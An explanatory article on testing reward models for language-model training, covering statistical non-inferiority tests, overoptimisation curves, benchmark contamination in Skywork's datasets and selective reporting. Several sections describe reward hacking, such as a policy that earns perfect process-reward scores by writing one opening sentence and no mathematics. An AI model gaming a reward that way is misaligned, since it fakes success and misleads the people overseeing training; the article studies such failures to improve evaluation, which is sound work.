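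Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered chains. They judged the reasoning invalid in 11.3% of the reordered chains, compared with 3.6% of those with extra steps and 1.1% of those with confident words. Shihab and colleagues removed the chains that the annotators rejected, but nobody checked most of the others by hand. Some of the fall after reordering may therefore reflect worse reasoning. The tests also cover only mathematics.

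### How large a loss the data can rule out

Even a well-designed perturbation test can be too small to support a claim. For example, NVIDIA's JudgeBench score of 81.4% is based on 350 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1 points either way. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many pairs, so narrowing this one to 1 point either way would take about 5,800.

Perturbation tests can be more precise than this, because the same pairs appear before and after the change. Only the judgements that change affect the estimate. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 pairs. After the perturbation, the reward model gets 60 pairs wrong that it had right before, and 40 right that it had wrong. Accuracy drops by (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 points. The standard error of the drop is

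√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/n) / n = √(100 − 0.4)/1,000,

which is about 1 point. The true drop could be larger than 2 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 3.6 points. If the developer ignored the pairing and compared accuracies of 90% and 88% as though they came from separate test sets, the upper bound would be about 4.3.

A non-inferiority test compares this upper bound with the margin. The model passes if the margin is 5 points, because the data make a drop that large unlikely. It doesn't pass if the margin is 3 points, because the developer doesn't have enough data to support that stronger claim. The true drop could still be below 3 points, since the best estimate is 2.

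Many developers would instead test whether the drop is statistically significant, but a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference or that the test was too small to find one. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057 here, just above the usual threshold. A developer might therefore write that the perturbation had "no significant effect". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns against this reasoning. The table shows the same 2-point drop in tests of three sizes.

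| Pairs | Lost / gained | P-value | Upper bound on the drop | 5-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 / 4 | 0.75 | 7.2 points | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 60 / 40 | 0.057 | 3.6 points | Pass | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 600 / 400 | Below 0.001 | 2.5 points | Pass | Pass |

A developer who relied on statistical significance would call the model robust after the smallest test and fragile after the largest. The non-inferiority test gives a more sensible answer. With 100 pairs, the drop could be as large as 7 points. With 10,000 pairs, the developer can be confident that there is a drop and that it is smaller than 3 points.

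Real evaluations also find differences that are statistically significant but small. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports such differences between the two languages for four AI models. They were at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's margin of 10. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant.

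A non-inferiority test limits only losses. To claim that Markdown makes no difference to the scores in either direction, a developer needs an equivalence test, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. The Skywork V2 model might pass a non-inferiority test for longer responses but fail an equivalence test, because length raised its confidence. Such increases matter in reinforcement learning because a policy can exploit anything that raises the score.

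### Choosing the margin and the number of pairs

The margin depends on how much harm the user can accept, so no statistical formula can supply it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of 2 points because that was the smallest difference its test could resolve. This is practical, but it doesn't show that losing 2 points is harmless. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) also uses 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated training runs of the same model differed by about that much, although the researchers checked this only after fixing the margin. This random variation is a useful lower limit for the margin, since a developer can hardly promise more stability than a second training run would give.

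The acceptable margin should depend on how the reward model will be used. Someone grading finished answers can treat a 3-point margin as roughly three extra errors per hundred pairs. The same margin is much less reassuring for best-of-N or reinforcement learning, where selection can make a small group of misjudged responses far more common.

The choice of margin also depends on the model's starting accuracy. Guessing between two responses gives 50% accuracy, so a reward model that falls from 90% to 85% loses an eighth of its advantage over guessing, while one that falls from 60% to 55% loses half. A developer with a weak reward model should therefore choose a smaller margin.

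Readers may disagree with the developer's choice of margin. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* addresses this by reporting the smallest margin that each comparison would pass, which is 3.6 points in the test of 1,000 pairs. A user who can tolerate 4 points can then rely on the result, but one who needs a margin of 2 points cannot. The developer should still fix the official margin before seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, discloses an exception. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the researchers had seen the main results, so they labelled the analysis exploratory.

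A developer can work out in advance how many pairs a claim will need. Suppose a perturbation changes 10% of judgements and the margin is 3 points. If the losses and gains cancel out, about 950 pairs give a 90% chance of passing. If the true drop is 1 point, the same chance requires about 2,100 pairs. A benchmark with 350 pairs, like JudgeBench, is too small for such a claim, because the model would pass only if the measured drop was about 0.2 points or less.

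Making several versions of each pair doesn't solve this problem. Ten paraphrases of each of 100 pairs give 1,000 results, but a reward model that misjudges one paraphrase will probably misjudge others of the same pair. If the developer treats all the results as independent, the interval will be too narrow. The developer can instead resample the original pairs, keeping each pair's paraphrases together, and recalculate the drop thousands of times. The spread of these drops gives the interval.

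The number of perturbations also affects how strict the test should be. If a developer claims that a reward model is robust to all of five named changes, each change can be tested at the 5% level. The claim is false if even one true drop exceeds the margin, but it then has at most about a 5% chance of passing, because that change must pass its own test. If the developer instead tests many changes and advertises whichever ones pass, a false claim is more likely to pass by chance. With 20 independent tests in which the true drop is exactly at the margin, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

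*PRISM* guards against this by dividing the 5% error rate among five equivalence claims, which leaves 1% for each. In the test of 1,000 pairs, a 1% error rate would raise the upper bound from 3.6 points to 4.3, which is still below the margin of 5, so the model would still pass. The correction works only if the developer counts every perturbation, so the card should also list the ones the model failed.

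## Testing whether the scores survive optimisation

Perturbation tests use a fixed set of responses, but a policy generates new ones throughout training. A reward model can therefore pass every such test and still be unsafe to train against.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain which errors cause the trouble. Suppose that a reward is the true quality of a response plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves. Each extra point of reward then brings, on average,

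Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of quality. If quality has a variance of 3 and the error has a variance of 1, this comes to 0.75. Some of the optimisation goes to waste, but more of it never makes the responses worse. In their experiments quality did eventually fall, so this kind of error can't be the whole explanation. They mainly blame responses that are unlike the reward model's training data. A test set of ordinary answers contains few such responses, so a high score on it leaves the question open.

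### The overoptimisation curves

To plot quality against optimisation, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response from the optimised policy, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, then average the natural logarithms of these ratios. A KL of 0 means that the policies are identical. At a KL of 4, the optimised policy's responses are typically about 55 times (e^4) as likely as they were at the start. Best-of-N needs no such measurement, because its KL follows from N:

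KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Human judgements were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

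- best-of-N: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope of the best-of-N curve is 1 − 0.5d, which reaches zero at d = 2. The KL is then 4, and the formula above gives N ≈ 147.

| N | KL | d | Gain in true reward |
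|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Going from 16 responses to 147 takes nine times as much computation and adds only 0.10. The peak's position also depends heavily on b. If b were 0.20, the peak would move to d = 2.5, or an N of about 1,400. A developer therefore can't assume that a value of N that is safe for someone else's reward model is safe for their own.

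With the same a and b, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d = 20, where KL is about 400. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-N to achieve a similar improvement, so this doesn't make it safer. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at values up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less well supported, and they note that it probably fails close to the starting policy.

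They also found that larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality held up for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL. The penalty for drifting from the original policy worked like stopping early and didn't improve the quality available at a given KL. They caution that this last result may depend on the training settings.

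### What later experiments added

Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

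A common remedy for overoptimisation is to collect new preferences on the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process, with eight runs of nearly every setup. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and training on the data from all earlier rounds worked best. A small amount remained after the fourth round with every method they tried. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

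Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If a reward model learned from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL of K, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)).

The smaller of K and ln M limits the possible improvement. Once K passes roughly ln M, further optimisation can add little and may do harm. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises ln M by only 2.3, which in best-of-N is about the KL added by sampling ten times as many responses.

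Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, values of N up to 8,192 and a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For their smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line in M explained only 57%. Diminishing returns are therefore well supported, at least in simulation. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

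Which reward model looks better can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained policies against generative reward models that reason before they judge, and a separate judge rated every policy on a common scale. The policy trained with a specially trained reward model was rated 803 by the separate judge at step 320. By step 460, its rating from its own reward model had risen from 1,808 to 1,972, but the separate judge's rating had fallen to 502. The separate judge never rated the policy trained with an off-the-shelf reward model above 542, but rated it higher than the other policy at step 460. The researchers don't treat the fall as proof that people would like the responses less, since the separate judge is also a model.

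The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests but often lose that advantage in policy training. But NVIDIA reports that such models reduce exploitation in its own training, so a developer shouldn't assume either result without a test.

### Training against process reward models

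The clearest example of high scores for poor output comes from mathematics, where answers can be checked. In a summary for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Tiwari and colleagues write that a policy trained on process reward scores got nearly perfect scores but solved under 4% of problems.

A policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult US school maths competition, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. The share of correct answers was tracked separately. In one run the reward model was a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, and in the other it was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model from the perturbation tests.

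| Reward model | Reward after training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 3–4% at best |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1.0, within 100 steps | 0% |

The Qwen model's scores barely changed when Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions, so a model card that reported only that test would have made the model look dependable. In training, however, the policy learned to write the same opening sentence for every problem and no mathematics. Each solution was scored by its lowest-scoring step, and a response that made no claims had no wrong step to bring its score down.

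The Skywork model rewarded elaborate but flawed reasoning instead. To find out how much of the increase came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In the earlier perturbation tests, rewording had barely changed the scores. Those tests used a larger version of the Skywork model, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that scores can be stable for ordinary solutions without being stable for optimised ones.

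The experiment has limits as evidence. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. Such a small policy might have failed at them with any reward. A comparison run that rewarded correct answers would have shown whether it could improve. Tiwari and colleagues also report no repeated runs. These limits don't change the finding that both reward models gave high scores to responses that were almost all wrong.

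### Tests built around known exploits

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so some researchers test reward models directly on the kinds of response that exploit them. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench from 1,203 pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one with a specific flaw. The pairs cover 13 types of flaw, including unsupported authority, missing steps in an argument, and answers to a slightly different question. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. In those pairs, the two responses have almost the same length and structure, so a reward model can't choose correctly by length alone.

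Eight scalar reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, gave the good response the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. Every model's accuracy was below 70% on at least one type of flaw, and several models were below chance. A 3-billion-parameter model had the lowest accuracy, 21.4%, on pairs where the bad response had lost its appropriate caveats. With 70 pairs of that type, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so the model clearly tended to score the overconfident answers higher. Another model's 40% accuracy on the same pairs could be chance.

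RewardHackBench shows that a reward model has a weakness, but not whether a policy will exploit it. The weakness may do no harm in training if the policy never produces responses that trigger it, and the policy can also exploit weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't cover. The test is most useful for deciding what to look for in a trained policy's responses. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to answers without caveats, its developer should count how often caveats disappear during training.

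### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

Developers could skip most of this work if benchmark accuracy predicted the quality of the trained policy well enough. Researchers have tested whether it does, using several methods, and have found very different results.

| Study | Use of the scores | Reward models | Measure of quality | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 113 | Seven task benchmarks | Correlation of 0.87 |
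| Malik and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 17 | Nine task benchmarks | Flat above a low threshold |
| Frick and colleagues | Direct preference optimisation | 9 | 12,190 human votes | Correlation of 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13 | Another reward model | Correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The strong result for best-of-N is unsurprising, because picking a good response from sixteen is similar to RewardBench 2's main task of picking the correct one from four. Best-of-16 is also a mild test of optimisation, with a KL of only 1.84. The correlation supports using RewardBench 2 scores to choose a reward model for best-of-N when N is small, but it doesn't show whether the scores are still useful at N = 1,000.

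In reinforcement learning, the same benchmark was mainly useful for identifying bad reward models. Malik and colleagues started from a policy that averaged 54.1 on their tasks. Training it with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 of a policy trained by direct preference optimisation.

Quality after training depended on how well the reward model matched the policy. It dropped sharply when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy on Tulu 3, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. It also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the ones used in policy training. Some of the reward models that failed this way had top benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own policy's base model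 instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Their results may also be too favourable to the reward models, because they come from the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) in each set of training runs. If quality rose and then fell during training, the results would show only the peak.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgements to measure quality. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with preferences from a different reward model, and let visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best copy scored 1,216 against 1,178 for the original, which means people would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The reward models used to train those four included NVIDIA's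 Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest in the experiment, and two from Skywork.

The best predictor was accuracy on a new set of human preferences, part of a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. With nine reward models, though, its correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Among these top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human ratings. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area. This is plausible, but they trained the policy on a fixed set of responses, which gives it less opportunity to exploit errors than reinforcement learning does.

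Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why accuracy can predict so poorly. In their analysis, a response generally becomes more likely in training only if its reward is above the policy's current average. Suppose that average is 0.5. If the reward model gives a good response 0.2 and a bad one 0.3, it has ranked them wrongly, but training discourages both. If it gives the bad response 0.9 instead, training encourages the bad response, yet both cases count as one error when accuracy is measured. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces also have little effect, and some errors even help. The policy can stay stuck for a long time on a mediocre answer that it already produces often, so scoring that answer too low may push the policy towards something better.

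Shang and colleagues then trained four policies with 13 reward models, three times each. They tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the trained policies' quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. They measured quality with another reward model, which may share errors with the ones they tested.

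Other measures may do better than benchmark accuracy. Zang and colleagues' risk score closely tracked the harm from perturbed training, though with only ten reward models. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.947 for a score that includes a check of a generative reward model's reasons, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which makes a high correlation with accuracy hard to achieve. Until such measures have worked on more policies, benchmark accuracy remains a surrogate endpoint, as extra heartbeats were in CAST.

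### A minimum protocol

A developer who recommends a reward model for best-of-N or reinforcement learning should report at least the following.

| Item | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Policies | Two, from different model families, with their base models and training prompts |
| Range | For best-of-N, up to four times the recommended N; for reinforcement learning, checkpoints beyond the recommended stopping point, with the KL at each |
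| Measure of quality | Human judges, checkable answers or an unrelated model, plus a count of specific failures |
| Repeated runs | Three for each policy, with different random seeds, and every curve shown |
| Stopping point | A rule fixed before the runs, and the results at that point |
| Falling quality | Reward and quality at the peak and at the end, with examples |

One of the policies should share the reward model's base model and the other should not, since Malik and colleagues saw the largest drops when the base models differed. If the reward model works only with the matching policy, the developer can still publish it and limit the robustness claim to that model family.

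The range of N has to extend past the recommended limit because a curve that stops there can't show how close the peak is. A claim for N = 64 would need 256 responses per prompt. The developer can reuse them for every smaller N by averaging the quality of the highest-reward response over all groups of that size. Four responses, for instance, form six pairs. The response with the highest reward is selected from three of these pairs, the next from two and the third from one, so their qualities are weighted 3:2:1. A problem can appear even at modest values of N. On a set of programming tasks, Frick and colleagues found that quality began to fall within 32 responses for many reward models.

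Independence from the reward model is the hardest requirement to meet. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used a gold model instead of human raters because people are expensive and slow. A gold model is fine for studying the shape of the curves, but it may reward the same mistakes as the reward model if both learned from the same data. Human raters can compare responses from a few checkpoints with those from the starting policy, without knowing which is which, so they don't have to score every response. With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, a preference rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so detecting a small decline would take more comparisons.

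A single measure of quality can also miss harm. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with visual reward models, describes cases where overall task success rises while a specific failure becomes more common. For a chatbot, the developer could count false citations or missing caveats as well as measuring the overall preference rate.

Repeated runs matter because reinforcement learning is noisy. If final quality varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±2.5 points with three runs and ±0.8 with eight. Three runs are therefore enough to detect a collapse like the one with the Qwen model, but not a 1-point difference between two reward models. Best-of-N involves no training, so the developer can estimate its error by resampling the prompts.

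The stopping rule could be a fixed KL, a fixed number of steps, or a fall in quality on a separate set of prompts. If developers choose the best checkpoint after seeing all the results, they should measure its quality again on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. They also need to say what the rule requires, because a user with no independent measure of quality can stop at a fixed KL but can't tell when quality falls.

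Quality will probably fall with most reward models if someone optimises hard enough, so a downturn doesn't disqualify one. The developer should set the recommended limit before quality starts to fall and state how much it falls beyond that limit. Suppose judges prefer the selected answer to a single random answer 58% of the time at N = 16, 61% at N = 64 and 52% at N = 256. The card could recommend N up to 64 for that policy and warn that most of the gain had disappeared at 256. It should also show the reward over the same range, because if the reward kept rising, users who watch only the reward won't see that quality has fallen.

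If quality never falls in the test, the card should give the highest N or KL tested, without implying that higher values are safe. A developer who lacks the resources for policy training can still publish the best-of-N curve and recommend the reward model only for best-of-N.

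## Showing that the test data were unseen

All of the tests above assume that the test items weren't in the reward model's training data. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in that data, breaks this assumption. A reward model trained on a benchmark's pairs can memorize which response wins each pair without learning what makes it better. Suppose a model judges 85% of new pairs correctly and 99% of the pairs in its training data. If a fifth of a benchmark's pairs are in that data, the model scores 87.8% on the benchmark, and the extra 2.8 points won't carry over to new pairs.

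A score can also rise without a leak if the developer uses the benchmark to guide development, because some changes raise the score only by luck. Skywork seems to have used a benchmark this way in 2024. In the V2 report, Liu and colleagues at Skywork suggest that developers watch benchmark scores as they add training data, and stop paying for more when another million pairs add less than about 0.3 points. This is a sensible way to control costs, but those benchmarks are then no longer an independent test.

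### What word matching misses

Developers usually search for leaks by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A 13-gram filter removes a training item if it shares any 13 words in a row with a test item. It would catch a copy of the apple problem with a new last sentence but miss "Mark got 4 of Jane's 12 apples before she bought another", although the arithmetic is the same. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can also hide a copy. Matching shorter runs finds more edited copies but flags more phrases that unrelated texts happen to share. Liu and colleagues found that even with 13-grams, about 23% of the flagged items were false alarms.

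Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much contamination gets past filters. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that would teach a model to solve a benchmark problem, however different the wording. They then ran several AI developers' filters on the confirmed matches. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% for a set of competition programming problems and 0.6% for a set of basic Python exercises. Some of these matches are hardly cheating. One exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain.

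Training Olmo 3 on reworded items from half of a benchmark of reasoning puzzles raised its accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. When reworded items made up a more realistic share of the training data, about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on the other items still rose by 10 to 11 points. A test item can therefore be missing from the training data and still be easier than a new problem. These results are for language models solving problems, so the effect on reward models may be larger or smaller.

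*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stricter filter that compares texts by meaning and has a language model check each possible match. It removed 20,671 items, which were only 0.09% of the training data it searched but matched 6% of the benchmark questions. A model card should therefore give the share of test items affected, not just the share of training data removed. A developer who can run only word matching should at least state its limits. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of language models, warns that its 8-gram filter won't find paraphrased or translated test items.

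### The overlap in Skywork's first dataset

Skywork released its first preference dataset, now called v0.1, in September 2024, and reward models trained on it reached the top of RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, then showed that the dataset overlapped with the benchmark. He posted the matches and his script under the username natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The script looked for shared runs of 7 to 13 words and found 673 matches with RewardBench prompts, equal to 23% of the benchmark, although a prompt that matched two of Skywork's sources would count twice. Almost four-fifths of the matches were in maths and programming.

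The leak was probably an accident. It came from a public dataset of prompts that Meta's Llama 3.1 model had written when given an empty conversation. Lambert thought Meta had most likely trained Llama on some of the same prompts, and that Llama then reproduced them. He added that some of RewardBench's prompts came from popular training datasets.

Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the dataset, trained new v0.2 models on the rest, and linked to Lambert's findings at the top of the model card. The scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the overlap had added little to the scores, which is plausible because Lambert's script compared only prompts, and the responses may have been different. This isn't proof, because reworded copies could have survived the filter and retraining alone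 can change a score by this much.

Like Skywork's dataset, NVIDIA's preference dataset HelpSteer2 overlapped with RewardBench. In October 2024 Saumya Malik, who later led the work on RewardBench 2, posted a file on Hugging Face with 65 entries for this overlap.

### Wang's test of the V2 models

Skywork didn't publish the preference pairs behind its V2 models when it released them, so nobody outside the company could repeat Lambert's search. In a July 2025 blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang tried an indirect test instead. Wang works at NVIDIA, a competitor, and led *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the paper behind the NVIDIA reward model that was 0.2 points behind Skywork's at the top of RewardBench in October 2024. He was suspicious because Skywork reported large gains on all seven benchmarks, even though scores on some of them are almost uncorrelated.

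Wang used the 154 JudgeBench items that test knowledge. Each prompt ends with an instruction to write the answer's letter five times, such as KKKKK, probably to help software find the answer. He deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five letters from the responses, which still gave the answer once. The correct response was the same as before, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about as well. He ran the test on five of Skywork's reward models, all with 8 billion parameters:

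| Reward model | Original items | Edited items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, built on Llama, extra data ("40M") | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, built on Llama | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, built on Qwen3 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| v0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The 40M model lost a net 21 items, while the other two V2 models lost 7 and 9. It started well ahead of the V2 model built on the same Llama base and finished behind it. This suggests that the 40M model had learned something specific to JudgeBench's format, most likely from its extra training data, which is the main difference between the two models.

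The test can't show that JudgeBench items were in the training data. Training prompts with the same kind of instruction could have taught the model the format without containing any test questions. These reward models also calculate their score from the last token of the response, so deleting text near the end might hurt their performance for reasons unrelated to contamination. The drop of about 5 points in every other model fits this explanation. Wang tested only Skywork's models, so it isn't clear how many points other developers' models would lose. He calls the design imperfect and writes that the 40M model "possibly (but not definitively)" benefited from gaming the benchmarks.

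The sample is also small. The 40M model's drop is 9 points larger than that of the related Llama model. Wang gives only net changes, so the margin of error on this difference can't be calculated exactly. At the 95% level, it is about 6 points if neither model went from wrong to right on any items, and about 10 points if each did so on ten.

Wang also considers whether the leak could be in Llama itself. He notes that Llama beats the newer Qwen3 as a base model by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, supposedly with the same preference data, but those figures are for the 40M model, which had more data. With the same data, Llama leads by 10.2 and 6.6 points. That lead is still large, and Skywork's preference pairs wouldn't explain it even if Skywork published them, because Meta keeps Llama's training data private.

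Some evidence favours Skywork. Its filter was meant to remove any training item that shared 13 words in a row with a benchmark prompt, and the sentence asking for five letters is 15 words long. The filter should therefore have caught exact copies of the instruction, unless Skywork judged them false alarms and put them back. The 40M model also had the highest RewardBench 2 score in Skywork's report, and that benchmark came out only a month before the V2 models, so Skywork had little time to tune for it.

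Skywork has since revised its report, and a version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. Liu and colleagues don't mention Wang's test in the revised report, but they describe a stricter search for leaks. They matched runs of 5 to 13 words across prompts and responses, used a language model to discard false matches, and found no further contamination. This makes copied test items less likely, but outsiders can't check the result without the data, and it doesn't explain the 21 lost items. Liu and colleagues also added policy training results, whose absence Wang had criticised, but none for the 40M model. Readers asked on the paper's Hugging Face page whether Skywork would release the preference data and got no answer there.

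### Why withholding data can pay

Wang argues more broadly that benchmarks reward developers who hide their training data. He borrows the argument from the economist George Akerlof, who showed in 1970 how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows the quality. Suppose half of the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half, the "lemons", are worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay only about $7,000. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and only lemons are left.

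In Wang's version, the buyers are people who choose a reward model by its benchmark scores. Anyone can find leaked test data in published training data, so a developer who publishes only the weights can inflate its score with much less risk of being caught. Careful, open developers look worse in comparison, and some may eventually give up.

The v0.1 case supports the first part of this argument. Lambert flagged models on the RewardBench leaderboard if he knew that their developers had used the contaminated dataset, and he could do so only because Skywork had published it. Openness also exposed a leak in Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a logic puzzle benchmark's test set in the model's training data, and Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

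The second part is a prediction, and Wang gives no evidence that open developers are leaving. Buyers of reward models also know more than Akerlof's car buyers, since Wang could test the 40M model using only its weights. He accepts that some developers have good business reasons to keep their data private. As a first step, he wants leaderboards to label every model as open-source, open-weight or closed. A label wouldn't reveal a leak, but unlike Lambert's flag, it wouldn't give developers a reason to hide their data.

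### Selective reporting

A developer with clean test data can still mislead readers by reporting only the best results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million comparisons of language models on Chatbot Arena. They found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, luck would add about 4 points to the best score on a benchmark the size of JudgeBench.

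Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time per company. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site. This doesn't weaken their case for publishing every score, because the inflation is a statistical effect that anyone can calculate.

Medicine has a partial remedy for hidden results like those of the unpublished antidepressant trials. US law requires companies to enter most drug trials in a public register soon after the first patient joins, and to name the main outcome. Anyone can then see if a company never reports the result or switches to another outcome.

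A reward model developer could likewise publish a dated plan, which might take a day to write, naming the benchmarks, perturbations and margins, and the rule for choosing the final version. But scoring a benchmark is so quick that a developer could run the test in secret and register the plan only after seeing a good result. A drug company could hardly run a 10,000-patient trial in secret before registering it. Advance registration is therefore much more convincing when the developer can't have the test data yet, either because someone else holds them or because nobody has collected them.

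### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it offers | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published training data | Anyone can search for leaks | Loss of a commercial advantage; checks on licences and privacy | Searches miss reworded items, and the base model's data may stay private |
| Private test set | Developers can't train on the items | Someone must write, label, run and replace the items | Outsiders can't check the labels |
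| Newly written prompts | Older models can't have seen them | Collection and checking by hand | They can leak as soon as they are public |
| Artefact-removal test | Signs of overfitting without the training data | A few hours of work | A drop has several possible causes |
| Registered test plan | Missing results and changed margins become visible | About a day of work | The developer may have run the test already |

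A private test set gives the strongest protection against direct copying, and Wang recommends it as a long-term solution. It works less well if it is the unpublished half of a public benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded items from one half also raised scores on the other. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. A developer who can submit 50 versions and see every score can pick one that scored well by chance, without seeing any test items, so whoever runs the test should limit the number of attempts.

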